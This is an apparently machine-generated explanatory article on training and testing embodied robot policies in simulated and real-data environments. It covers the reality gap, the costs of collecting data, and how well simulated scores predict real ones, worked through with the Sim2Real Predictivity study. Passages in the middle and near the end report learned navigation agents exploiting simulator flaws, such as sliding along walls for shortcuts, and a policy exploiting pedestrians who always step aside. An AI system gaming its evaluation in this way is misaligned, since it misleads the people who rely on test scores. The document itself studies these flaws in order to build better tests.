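# Simulated and Real-Data Environments for Embodied AI: Building Them, Training in Them and Testing Whether Results Transfer

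## Environments for embodied AI and the reality gap

Embodied AI is the study of artificial systems that perceive and act through a body, such as a wheeled robot, a car or a walker in a virtual city. What such a system sees next depends on what it has just done, so it needs an environment to act in, whereas an image classifier can learn from a fixed collection of photographs. The environment may be a real street or a simulation. Researchers do most of the training and much of the testing in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody, an experiment can restart from exactly the same state, and one graphics processor can run thousands of simulated robots at once. However, robots that do well in simulation often do worse in the physical world.

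### A robot looking for a shop door

A delivery robot told to "Go to Starbucks" can use map coordinates to get near the shop, but location data usually mark the shop as a whole, not its entrance. *Bridging the Indoor-Outdoor Gap* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this last stretch, where the robot has to rely on its camera. From far away, the robot must work out whether the café is in view at all. As it gets closer, the sign is a better guide than the door, which fills only a small part of the image and looks much like the doors beside it. At close range, the sign leaves the frame and the robot has to find the door without it.

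A developer could train or test this robot in several kinds of environment. One is a hand-built 3D town. *OpenBench* (2025) provides three, of different sizes, in the robot simulator Gazebo, with house numbers on the doors and a matching street map. Another is a graph of street photographs, in which the robot jumps from one panorama to the next along fixed links. The developer could also scan the street and drive the robot through the copy, or use a world model, a network that generates the next video frames in response to the robot's actions. Finally, the robot could run on the street itself. *UrbanVerse* (2025) describes trials of a Coco delivery robot and a four-legged Unitree Go2 in 16 real scenes, including narrow gates, ramps and a pavement blocked by parked cars.

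The robot in any of these places is an embodied agent, an AI system that perceives through sensors and acts from a particular location in the world. Its policy is the rule or trained network that turns its observations into its next action. Zhao and colleagues write the policy π as a_t = π(o_{t−h:t}, l), where a_t is the action at time t, o_{t−h:t} is the recent camera images going back h steps, and l is the instruction. They set h to 10, and their actions are waypoints for the next five steps.

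Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. *UrbanVLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a VLA for delivery robots. It takes in the next 40 metres of a navigation app's route, as 20 points and a phrase such as "turn right in 30 meters", and outputs a path to drive. Such apps get the order of the streets right, but their routes often don't line up with the pavement, so the team added random noise to the training routes to make the network rely on its cameras. A single policy may be trained on data from several kinds of environment. UrbanVLA's training data came from a simulator, from web videos of people walking through cities and, in the last stage, from about 40 hours of simulated driving and 8 hours of real driving in Beijing.

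A rollout, or episode, is one attempt at a task, from the starting state to success, failure or time-out. Definitions of success vary widely. In the front-door deliveries of *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026), the robot succeeds if it comes within 1 metre of the goal in 300 seconds. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026) requires the robot's centre to cross the entrance and the robot to stop at a valid spot indoors. Zhao and colleagues report that the same policy succeeds in 34% of cases when the success threshold is 0.1 metres from the target, 70% at 0.2 metres and 90% at 0.3 metres.

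A setting is closed-loop when each action changes what the agent observes next. Using images of real streets does not guarantee this. Zhao and colleagues turned 55,000 street images into more than 100 hours of generated video, but each clip follows a route to a shop that a planner had already chosen. A network can learn from the clips, but it cannot leave the route and see the result. This matters because mistakes compound. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives the standard result for a policy that imitates an expert. If the policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and a bad step adds at most 1 to the loss, the excess loss over T steps can grow as T²ε. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that is of the order of 100, whereas independent errors would add up to about 1. This worst case arises because an early mistake can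 take the robot somewhere the expert never went, where the policy has had no training.

### Sorting environments

Two questions separate the candidates: where the appearance and layout come from, and what the agent's actions can change.

In *A Survey of Embodied AI*, Duan, Yu and colleagues (2021) divided simulated scenes into game-based scenes, built from ready-made 3D models, and world-based scenes, built from scans of real places. Scans look more like reality, which they expected to help transfer, but models are already divided into objects, which makes it easy to add moving parts such as a hinged cabinet door. Only two of the nine simulators they compared, Habitat-Sim and iGibson, used scans, because scanning took far more resources. A real-data environment takes its appearance or layout from photographs, video, scans or maps of actual places. There are now more ways to build one, and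 *360CityArena* (2026) lists 3D reconstruction, Google Street View and converted city video among them. The hand-built towns of *OpenBench* do not qualify, even though they come with map data, because their makers generated the maps from the invented towns. These maps are therefore unlikely to have the mismatches with the streets that Li and colleagues had to handle.

Simulators differ in what an agent's actions can change. In the most limited, an action only selects the next image. The Matterport3D simulator, as *Aligning Cyber Space with Physical World* (2024) describes it, divides scanned buildings into discrete viewpoints and lets the agent step between neighbouring ones. Other simulators let the agent move freely and collide with things. AI2-THOR also lets it change the state of objects by command, while in SAPIEN it has to swing a hinged part by physical action. Other people and vehicles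 may also move or react. *SimWorld-Robotics* (2025), which presents a synthetic city with moving crowds and traffic, considers static street-view settings only partial substitutes for a real city because nothing in them moves.

| Environment | Source of appearance and layout | What the robot's actions can change |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built 3D town | Designers and libraries of 3D models | Its position and its contacts; doors and passers-by if someone has programmed them |
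| Graph of street photographs | Panoramas of real streets | Which panorama comes next |
| Scanned street | Photographs, video or laser scans of one place | Its position; objects only after someone separates them from the scan and adds physics |
| Generated video world | A network trained on video, started from an image or a prompt | Whatever the network has learned to depict as a consequence |
| The street itself | The street | Everything, at real risk |

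The more realistic an environment looks, the harder it tends to be to change. *Physical AI* points out that a reconstructed scene still lacks collision shapes, joints and physical properties. In *X-Nav Technical Report*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), who worked with a walking humanoid, dealt with this by overlaying two versions of an office lobby. One, made by Gaussian splatting, consists of many small coloured blobs and supplies the camera view. The other is a mesh that supplies depth and collisions. Generated worlds have a different weakness. A system such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3 holds no explicit list of objects and their positions, so a tester can inspect only the consequences it predicts.

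The field began with game engines. DeepMind Lab (2016) ran on a Quake engine, and AI2-THOR (2017) offered 120 rooms built in Unity. The Matterport3D Simulator, Gibson and Habitat then used scanned buildings, and Habitat could load several scan collections, according to *Vision-Language Navigation* (2021). For outdoor navigation, environments such as Touchdown linked street photographs of real cities into graphs. *WayTrace* (2026) traces vision-language navigation, the task of following written directions by sight, to both these street graphs and the indoor benchmarks. Recent environments again include physics and crowds. *SidewalkBench* (2026), for instance, compares nine navigation models on simulated pavements with simulated pedestrians. Robots have meanwhile begun to complete whole journeys, such as the 96.6 metres that Huang and colleagues' humanoid walked from an office lobby to the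 entrance of a shop in the next building.

### The parts of the reality gap

The reality gap is the set of differences between a simulated environment and the physical one that change how a policy behaves. Concern about it predates modern robot learning. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought it nearly certain that "programs which work well on simulated robots will completely fail on real robots".

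Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define the reality gap mathematically. An environment has a transition model, which determines what state follows when the robot takes an action, and an observation model, which determines what the sensors report in each state. The reality gap is mainly the average divergence between the simulated and real versions of these two models, over the situations that occur in reality. The performance gap is |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the expected score of a policy π. If a policy does not depend on what the simulator gets wrong, the performance gap can be narrow even when the reality gap is wide, which is why Aljalbout and colleagues hold that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary. A narrow performance gap does not prove that a policy is good, however, since a robot that never moves fails equally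 in simulation and in reality.

The taxonomy has four groups: dynamics, perception and sensing, actuation and control, and system design. The delivery robot could have problems in all four.

Errors in appearance are a type of perception error. Simpler renderers assume an ideal pinhole camera and leave out lens flare and rolling-shutter distortion. Huang and colleagues' humanoid stepped from a lobby into low evening sun, and a policy trained only on cleanly lit signs might fail to recognise the café's sign in such glare. Geometric errors arise because simulators simplify shapes to save computing time. The delivery benchmark in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* checks for steps of 10 centimetres or more where robots stall. A coarse scan could smooth a kerb of that height into a ramp.

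Contact physics covers friction, slipping and the way materials give under pressure. Simulators reduce all of these to rough formulas. *Physical AI* gives the hypothetical example of a fleet of robots that open office drawers. The drawer slides out in simulation, but the real one stalls because the simulation left out its soft-close damper and catch. The delivery robot could fail in the same way at a café door with a spring closer.

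Jakobi and colleagues tested the effect of sensor noise directly. They evolved controllers for a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across in simulation with no noise, with the noise level measured on the real robot, and with double that level, then loaded the controllers onto the real robot. Its behaviour matched the simulation very well when the simulated noise was realistic. The evidence is modest, since they made only thirty runs, scored the behaviour by eye and chose a robot that they admitted was easier to simulate than most. Noise on modern robots is also less regular. Depth cameras lose readings on shiny or transparent surfaces, such as glass shop entrances, whereas many simulators add the same bell-curve noise everywhere.

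Actuation and delay also contribute to the reality gap. In most simulators, a motor delivers the commanded force immediately. Real motors lag, gears have play, and a draining battery reduces the available torque. Computation also takes time. One of the two versions of Huang and colleagues' humanoid takes a new picture about every four seconds and keeps walking in between, so it has already moved by the time the network chooses a point to walk to.

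The behaviour of people and other machines is perhaps the hardest part of an environment to specify. Simulated pedestrians usually follow preset patterns with a few simple reactions, and a policy can learn to exploit them, for example by driving straight at people who always step aside. Other robots can also behave unexpectedly, and a simulation with only one robot leaves this out. At the end of August 2026, a deployment error made several Coco robots in Chicago reroute at the same time as they left their station, and they clogged a pavement, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

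System design covers the remaining differences, such as lost radio packets, emergency stops and rewards that depend on information no real robot has. *Physical AI* adds two gaps that have more to do with the choice of task than with physics. A distribution gap occurs when the robot meets places and objects that its training never covered. An objective gap occurs when success in the simulator is not success in reality. According to Huang and colleagues, standard indoor navigation benchmarks have both gaps, because the routes run 10 to 15 metres inside one building, nothing moves, and stopping within 3 metres of the goal counts as success. Their results show that the 3-metre rule can be misleading. In the copied lobby, extra training on corrected mistakes raised success from 40% to 80% at 3 metres, but at 1 metre, the relevant threshold for a robot that has to reach a door, success fell from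 28% to 20%.

### Training, testing and copying

"Simulation" can refer to three activities, and the results of one are easily credited to another. In training in simulation, a policy learns from simulated experience. Putting that policy on a physical machine is called sim-to-real transfer. Testing in simulation can involve a policy that has never trained there. For example, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) discusses SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot workspaces designed to test policies that learned from real data. Real-to-sim uses measurements to copy a particular place, object or robot into simulation. The copy may then be used for training, for testing or for neither.

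If a training simulator is faulty, the policy will be weak, and a real trial will expose it. Errors in a test are harder to detect because they give a wrong verdict on a policy that may be good, and only real trials can reveal the mistake. Huang and colleagues scanned a lobby, trained on 400 routes in the copy and evaluated on 100 others in the same copy. The 80% result therefore applies to the copy, and any flaw in the copy affected both training and test. For the physical lobby, they describe a walk to the vending machines but give no success rate. "Zero-shot" usually means that nobody fine-tuned the policy on the target robot, but as *Physical AI* notes, real data may still have been used to measure friction, rebuild the scene or choose which version of the policy to keep.

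### Fidelity and predictivity

Fidelity is how closely an environment matches reality in appearance, geometry, physics, sensing and the behaviour of other agents. Predictivity is how well results in simulation predict results in reality, regardless of how realistic the simulation looks.

Papers use the word "fidelity" differently. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) applies it in reinforcement learning to the real-world success of policies trained in the simulator. In practice, a simulator can have one of these properties without another. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports trials of robot-arm policies in a generated video world and on the physical robot, on four tasks with 20 starting arrangements each. Scores were slightly too high in the video world, but policies that did better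 there also tended to do better in reality, so the scores are good enough for choosing between policies but not for guaranteeing a success rate. A closer copy also does not always make a better training environment. In an experiment that *Physical AI* cites, policies trained in one faithful copy of a scene succeeded in the real scene 25% of the time, compared with 90% for policies trained across a set of looser imitations.

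Simulators that closely copy reality can also mislead testers. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences from reality can make it hard to turn gains in simulation into gains on a real robot, and it relies on many varied scenes instead of one careful replica. Testers therefore can't validate a simulator by its visual realism. They have to run the same policies in simulation and on real robots and compare the scores, by correlation or by rank.

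## When to build on real imagery and map data

Using real photographs, scans and maps takes money and effort, so a developer has to decide whether a test needs them. The argument for using them rests on several claims, each of which has met with objections. Developers need a substitute for physical trials, which are too slow, expensive and risky to be the only test. Hand-made worlds lack the variety of real places, and photographs from the Internet differ from what a moving agent sees. Street imagery with map coordinates avoids both problems, and the map also supplies correct answers and live information.

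### The limits of physical trials

*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) calls physical experiments "expensive, slow, and difficult to reproduce". *PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 600 trials on a two-armed robot to compare three sources of training data on five tabletop tasks. The study that introduced the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient, a measure of how closely simulated scores track real ones, took 40.5 hours of robot trials. Developers have to repeat the trials when they change the policy, and each failure on a street could hurt someone.

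The falling price of robots is one argument for testing on hardware instead of imagery. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the research robot he used in 2014 cost $400,000, the arms he later bought for his university lab cost $30,000 each, and his company's arms cost about $3,000 each. Cheap arms allow more trials in parallel, but someone still has to supervise and reset them, and they all stand in the same few buildings. *V-IRL* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) places software agents in street photographs of real cities. Its project page says researchers can't test agents in varied places outside the lab because of the cost and physical limits of hardware.

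### What photographs of real places add

Hand-made virtual towns tend to look alike because designers reuse the same 3D models. *360CityArena* rates two 3D city simulators, CARLA and EmbodiedCity, low for both photorealism and structural complexity. It gives high ratings to an environment made from Street View panoramas and to its own, made from 360-degree video of Tokyo's Akihabara district. These ratings are the team's own judgement and favour its own environment. Even so, a designer would struggle to invent Akihabara's mix of narrow pavements, dense advertising and electronic signs.

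This claim is weaker now that software can generate variety. Kim and colleagues offer more than 230,000 indoor scenes, including 110,000 generated with the help of a language model across 101 types of place, such as museums and cat cafés. But a generator still works from a stock of objects and rules, so Japanese shop signs appear only if someone thinks to include them. Yang and colleagues' vision models had weaker results in Tokyo, Hong Kong and Buenos Aires, which a test town with only English signs would have hidden. Real streets are therefore the safer source for tasks that depend on signs and shopfronts.

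Ordinary web photographs also show real places and cost almost nothing, but photographers choose what to put in the middle of the frame. Yang and colleagues describe vision models trained and tested on such pictures as "more open-Internet than open-world". One of their agents, following directions through San Francisco, walked past an Apple Store because only the shop's steel wall was visible from where it stood, a spot from which few people would have photographed the shop.

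Street View is biased too, because most of its pictures are taken from a camera car on the roadway rather than from the pavement. Two of Yang and colleagues' tests, on recognising types of business and guessing what a visitor could do there, use pictures from Google's place database instead of street views. Those pictures centre on a single business, much as web photographs do, so the argument about framing supports only their tests of finding shops and following directions.

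### Answers and live information from maps

Real imagery would be of little use for testing if people had to label all of it. The 175 tasks in *360CityArena* took about 60 hours to construct, or about 20 minutes each. Yang and colleagues avoided most manual labelling by using place records as the answer key. When a vision model draws a box around a shop in a street photograph, their program projects the box from the camera as a widening 3D wedge and looks for place records inside it, up to a set distance. The nearest record counts as the correct answer, because a nearer building would probably hide those behind it. If the wedge contains no record, the program counts the detection as a mistake.

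Any error in the records therefore becomes an error in the score. A vision model that spots a newly opened café loses a point if the café isn't in the database yet, and the nearest record could belong to an upstairs office with no sign. A tester can check a sample by hand to estimate how often the records are wrong. Some error may be acceptable when testing whether a model recognizes types of place, because the test can run anywhere Street View has coverage. But the records don't mark entrances, so testing whether a robot has found the door still requires human labels.

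Coordinates also let an agent look up current information about a place. Yang and colleagues' agents get routes and restaurant reviews from Google's map service, and rents from a property service. A delivery robot could look up a café's opening hours in the same way, whereas in an invented town someone would have to make them up. But live information changes, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. In the *V-IRL* paper, an agent choosing lunch for a student from Sichuan recommends a shop selling fried skewers, while on the project page the same agent recommends a different restaurant for the same task. Changed records could explain the difference, but so could chance in the language model's output. A tester who needs exact repetition has to use a saved, dated copy of the records instead of live information.

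### The case for invented worlds

The most serious limitation of recorded imagery is that an agent can't push, open or break anything in it. In *360CityArena*, the agent moves along paths that a camera has already travelled, and the view jumps where one recording meets the next. Pedestrians and cars move, but they never step aside or brake for the agent, so a policy that would knock people over can still get a perfect score.

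Recordings also go out of date. A panorama can still show a café that the map record correctly lists as closed. Coverage is uneven too. Google Street View had more than 220 billion images by May 2022, but they are concentrated where Google has chosen to drive, and wealthy districts tend to get more frequent updates than poor ones. Recordings rarely include emergencies such as a child running into the road, and a tester can't rerun one with the child a metre closer.

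In an invented world, a tester can place a child anywhere and repeat the scene many times, changing only the lighting. Scores from some invented worlds also predict real results well. Kim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real scores.

The best evidence for training in such worlds comes from *MolmoB0T* (2026), a sister project of *MolmoSpaces*. *MolmoB0T* describes a policy trained on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations and no real-robot data. In 120 real trials of picking up and placing objects, it succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence whose training included more than 10,000 hours of real-world data. The two policies also differ in design, so the team trained a copy of π0, an older Physical Intelligence model, on simulated data alone. The copy reached 46.5%, well above the original π0. In a separate experiment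 with the number of demonstrations fixed at 50,000, adding more houses had little effect on picking. This suggests that variety of places matters less when the task depends mainly on the shape of the object in front of the gripper.

The simulated data covered only rigid and hinged objects, and success with hinged objects was limited. On real doors, the robot grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, although hardware faults contributed to the failures.

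Zhang and colleagues provide evidence on the other side. In their system, an AI coding agent uses one recording of a robot at the place where it will work to rebuild the task in simulation and write a controller that solves it. The simulator supplies exact movements, and a video model redraws the scene to look like the real photographs. The team also rendered the same movements in ordinary simulator graphics with random textures and lighting. Policies trained on the photographic version succeeded in 93 of 100 real trials, compared with 26 for those trained on the ordinary version. Because the movements were identical, the difference must come from the images.

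The two results are compatible if the quantity and variety of training data can make up for unrealistic images. Zhang and colleagues used 100 episodes per task, whereas *MolmoB0T* used 1.7 million demonstrations with varied lighting, textures and camera positions. Neither paper tests this explanation directly. If it is right, real imagery is most useful to a developer who has little data and knows where the robot will operate.

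### The case for real-world data

Some roboticists would rather skip simulation, at least for tasks that involve handling objects. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot data, recorded while people steered robots through tasks, came to about one year. Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but calls it unreliable for manipulation, where an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot drops a glass. Goldberg proposes putting robots into paid work early and saving the data they record. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years of sorting parcels. Roboticists are divided over whether to gather more data or rely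 on conventional engineering, according to The Robot Report, but Goldberg wants to combine the two.

The volume of real data has grown quickly since then. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025 by the robotics company Generalist, reports 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of real manipulation data, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. By April 2026, Generalist had half a million hours. However, the base model learns from people wearing low-cost recording devices, not from robots, so these hours lack the motor commands that accompany video in the data Goldberg was counting. The company considers teleoperation expensive and says that its newest model, GEN-1, needs only about one hour of robot data per task. On several tasks, GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the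 time.

Levine's more fundamental objection to simulation is that an agent can rehearse in a simulator, but "information about the world needs to get injected into the system" from somewhere. He expects simulation to become more useful once a model has learned from plenty of real data. Street photographs and scans partly meet this objection because they add facts about real places that no programmer had to know, but they don't record friction or weight, which a robot hand most needs to learn about.

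### What the data cost

Several papers besides Zhang and colleagues' compare the cost of teleoperated and simulated demonstrations. They include *BioAgent-World* (2026), which covers 11 robot skills, *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), which starts from a scan and a video of a person doing the task, and *LEGS* (2026), which trains a humanoid in a Gaussian-splat copy of a scene.

| Comparison | Teleoperated robot | Simulation |
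|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: one hour of data | About $290 in labour in North America (estimate); $117 in China (quote) | $107 for the first hour of a task, $81 for each further hour |
| *BioAgent-World*: 2,200 accepted episodes | 36.8 hours; 73.6 person-hours | 7.54 hours on eight graphics processors; about 3 person-hours |
| *Real2Sem2Real*: one episode | 48 seconds of operator time | 3.6 seconds of computing, after 1 minute of filming and scanning and about 25 minutes of processing |
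| *LEGS*: 50 episodes | 1.5 hours; at least as long again for each new appearance | 0.5 hours of computing; 0.1 hours for each new appearance |

*Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) likewise found that collecting data in simulation was about five times as fast as teleoperation, but filming people was as fast as simulation. Simulation's price advantage can also disappear. Zhang and colleagues' simulated data are only slightly cheaper than the Chinese quote, and only if the video model runs on rented processors. With a commercial video service, rendering one episode would cost $12 to $63, compared with about $3 for a teleoperated episode in North America.

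A policy may also learn less from a cheap episode. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated demonstrations produced worse policies than the same number of teleoperated ones because they contained needless wrist rotations. They produced better policies only when the team used many more of them. An hour of teleoperation at $290 is affordable for a single task if an hour is enough. Costs grow much faster for a test that must cover hundreds of streets, and real imagery has a clearer advantage there.

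### Matching the environment to the question

| Question | Least costly environment able to answer it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Does it recognise places? | Street photographs with place records | Performance in other light, or after signs change |
| Can it follow directions? | Linked panoramas or 360-degree video | Whether it can steer between the recorded points |
| Does it avoid collisions? | A simulator with solid shapes and free movement; a scan if the robot relies on cameras | The effects of delay, slippery ground and sensor faults |
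| Can it grasp objects? | Generated rooms with a physics engine for rigid objects; a real robot for contacts the engine can't reproduce | Wear, friction and unusual materials |
| Does it behave well around people? | Supervised trials with people, after simulated crowds have ruled out the worst policies | Behaviour in other cultures and in larger crowds |
| Does it cope with rare hazards? | A hand-built scene with the hazard placed on purpose | How often the hazard occurs, and hazards nobody thought of |

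A company that wants its delivery robot to reach cafés in Tokyo can begin with a few thousand street photographs and check whether each policy picks out the right shop among Japanese signs. Only policies that pass need further testing, first on linked panoramas, where the company can check whether they take the correct turnings. Neither test includes physical obstacles, so the next step is a simulator with solid kerbs and bollards, and with a scan of one real street if the robot steers by camera. A designer can also add a cyclist who comes round a blind corner. Only the few remaining policies need supervised trials at real cafés, where the robot has to deal with customers in the doorway and spring-loaded doors.

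A kitchen robot that puts apples in a drawer and folds towels needs a different plan. Street imagery is irrelevant, but generated kitchens can show which policy copes best with unfamiliar fruit and drawers. If the robot will work in one known kitchen and the developer has little data, it is worth photographing that kitchen for training. Towel folding calls for more caution about simulation. Zhang and colleagues trained a towel-folding policy in simulation, but their system first ran short trials to check that the simulated cloth could do what the task required. If the cloth fails such a check, the developer should use a real arm and a real towel instead. The developer should also run some trials with the real drawer, since its catch may be stiffer than the simulated one.

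## How to measure whether a simulator predicts reality

A delivery company that discards most of its policies after cheap simulated tests saves money only if those policies would also have done badly on the street. To find out, it has to test some of the discarded policies on the street and compare those scores with the simulated ones. The design of the comparison and the choice of statistic determine what the company can conclude.

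### The paired design

In a paired test, a team runs the same policies on the same tasks in simulation and in the real world, then plots each policy's simulated score against its real one. Because the policies are the same, any difference between a policy's two scores must come from the environment, the test conditions or chance. The team should include both weak and strong policies, because nobody can tell whether a simulator ranks policies correctly if they are all about equally good.

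Matching simulated tasks to real ones takes care, because test settings alone can change a model's success rate. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) kept VLAs fixed and changed only the conditions of simulated tests. A VLA predicts several actions from each camera image and carries out some or all of them before processing the next image. On tasks that involved picking up a named object, the VLA π0.5 succeeded 85.7% of the time when it carried out 50 actions between images and 98.2% when it carried out 10. A team that used 50 on the robot and 10 in the simulator could mistake this 12.5-point difference for a reality gap.

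Starting positions matter even more. π0.5 and another VLA, X-VLA, succeeded in about 98% of trials from the standard positions. Ide and colleagues then moved the target object by 4 to 12 centimetres, to places where a third model usually succeeded. Success fell to 89.5% for π0.5 and 22.1% for X-VLA. Someone placing objects by eye for a real trial could easily be off by 4 centimetres.

Some studies compare simulated and real scores from different policies. *H2RBench* (2026) compares methods of teaching robots from recordings of people. For each method, it trained one policy with simulated robot demonstrations and tested it in simulation, then trained another with real robot demonstrations and tested it on a real robot. The results show whether a method that works well in simulation also works well in reality, which is useful to someone choosing a method. But they can't isolate the simulator's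 errors, because the training data changed too.

### Scoring one policy

The simplest score is the success rate, (1/N) Σ S_i, where N is the number of rollouts and S_i is 1 if rollout i succeeds and 0 if it fails. It is imprecise when N is small. A policy that succeeds in 14 of 20 rollouts has a success rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%.

For navigation, many researchers also use SPL, or success weighted by path length. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended it on behalf of a working group that wanted to make results comparable:

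SPL = (1/N) Σ S_i × ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i)

Here ℓ_i is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and p_i is the length of the path the agent took. If the shortest route to a café is 40 metres and the robot drives 50, it scores 0.8 for that trip. If it never arrives, it scores 0. An agent can have an SPL of 0.5 because it reaches only half its goals, each by the shortest route, or because it reaches every goal by a route twice as long as necessary, so it helps to report the success rate as well.

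The working group also tightened the definition of success. The agent has to signal that it has finished, and only its position at that moment counts, so passing near the goal without recognising it is not a success. By default, the agent must stop within two body widths of the goal. Testers should measure that distance along a path the agent could take, since a goal two metres away may be behind a wall.

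SPL doesn't measure time. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes that pausing or turning on the spot doesn't lower an agent's SPL, and that SPL favours tight turns around obstacles even when a wider curve would be faster. A simulator could therefore predict a robot's SPL accurately and still be wrong about how long the robot takes to reach its goal.

### Nine agents in a scanned lab

The founding study of predictivity is *Sim2Real Predictivity*, by Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020, first posted in 2019). Their simulator was Habitat, which loads scanned buildings and had just been used for a public navigation contest. They wanted to know whether results like the contest's would hold on a physical robot.

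The robot was a LoCoBot, a small wheeled machine with a colour and depth camera. It had to drive to a point, given as a distance and direction, and stop within 20 centimetres of it. The team arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre lab in three layouts of increasing difficulty. They scanned each layout with a 3D camera, which took about ten minutes, and loaded the scan into Habitat. They also gave the simulated agent the robot's dimensions and field of view.

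There were nine agents, one for each combination of three kinds of camera input and three training set-ups. All had trained in simulations of other buildings, and none had seen the lab. Each agent made each of five trips three times in each of the three layouts, which gave 405 runs on the robot and 405 in the simulated copy. A laser scanner tracked the real robot's position with an average error of about 7 centimetres, accurate enough to apply the 20-centimetre rule.

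Kadian and colleagues summarised the results with the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC). This is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the agents' simulated scores x_i and their real scores y_i:

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[Σ(x_i − x̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)²]

The bars mark averages over the agents. SRCC is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and close to 0 if there is no linear relationship. With the contest's settings, SRCC was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success. Almost every agent succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while real success rates varied widely, so the simulated success rate was almost useless for choosing an agent.

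Much of the problem came from collisions. When a simulated agent drove into a wall, it slid along the surface, whereas the real LoCoBot stops when its bumper touches something. Agents had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line between its start and end, even if that line went through an obstacle, so a slide could count as a shorter path than any real robot could take. Sliding was common in other simulators too, and DeepMind Lab had it on by default.

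The team then tried every combination of sliding on or off and 11 levels of random motor error. SRCC was highest with sliding off and no motor error, at 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success. The best setting had no motor error even though real motors are imprecise, which suggests the error model didn't match the robot's behaviour in this lab. SRCC also depended on the quality of the scan, falling by 23% when the team deleted 5% of the triangles in the scanned surface.

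### Working through the nine scores

Kadian and colleagues published the SPL scores behind these correlations. In the table, motor error is relative to the error model's full strength.

| Camera input | Motor error in training | Sliding in training | Real SPL | Simulated SPL, sliding on | Simulated SPL, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Half | Off | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth | Full | Off | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
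| Depth estimated from colour | Half | Off | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Depth estimated from colour | Full | Off | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Colour | Half | Off | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour | Full | Off | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Depth | None | On | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Depth estimated from colour | None | On | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour | None | On | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

With sliding on, the sum of the products in the formula is 0.0892, and the two sums of squares are 0.1808 for simulation and 0.1201 for reality. The correlation is therefore 0.0892 / √(0.1808 × 0.1201), or about 0.61. With sliding off, the same calculation gives 0.1135 / √(0.1411 × 0.1201), or about 0.87. Both match the published values apart from rounding.

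Sliding also inflated the score of an agent that had not learned to exploit it. The agent in the sixth row trained with sliding off, yet it scored 0.69 when tested with sliding on, compared with 0.42 with sliding off and 0.44 in reality. Sliding probably carried it past obstacles that would have stopped the robot.

Nine agents are a small sample, so both correlations are uncertain. A common way to estimate the uncertainty is Fisher's method, which converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of points. For nine agents, that is 0.408, so the 95% interval extends 0.80 on either side of z. Converted back to correlations, the intervals are wide:

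| Score and setting | SRCC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SPL, sliding on | 0.603 | −0.10 to 0.90 |
| SPL, sliding off | 0.875 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| Success, sliding on | 0.18 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| Success, sliding off | 0.844 | 0.41 to 0.97 |

With sliding on, the SPL results are consistent with anything from no relationship to a very strong one. With sliding off, the relationship is almost certainly positive, but it could be anywhere from moderate to nearly perfect. Fisher's method also assumes that the agents are an independent random sample, but these nine shared one network design and one set of training buildings, so the intervals may be too narrow for other kinds of agent.

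Both correlations use the same real scores, so the overlap between their intervals doesn't show that turning sliding off made no difference. Williams's test, which accounts for the shared scores, gives a p-value of about 0.14 for the SPL improvement. If the setting had no effect on the correlation, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven.

The reported result may also be too optimistic, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same real runs with which they reported it. The best of 22 combinations will tend to look better on those runs than it would on new data. The risk is limited here, since the winning combination differs from the contest's only in sliding, and there is a clear physical reason to turn sliding off. An unbiased estimate would still need agents or rooms that were not used to choose the settings.

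### Rankings and costly mistakes

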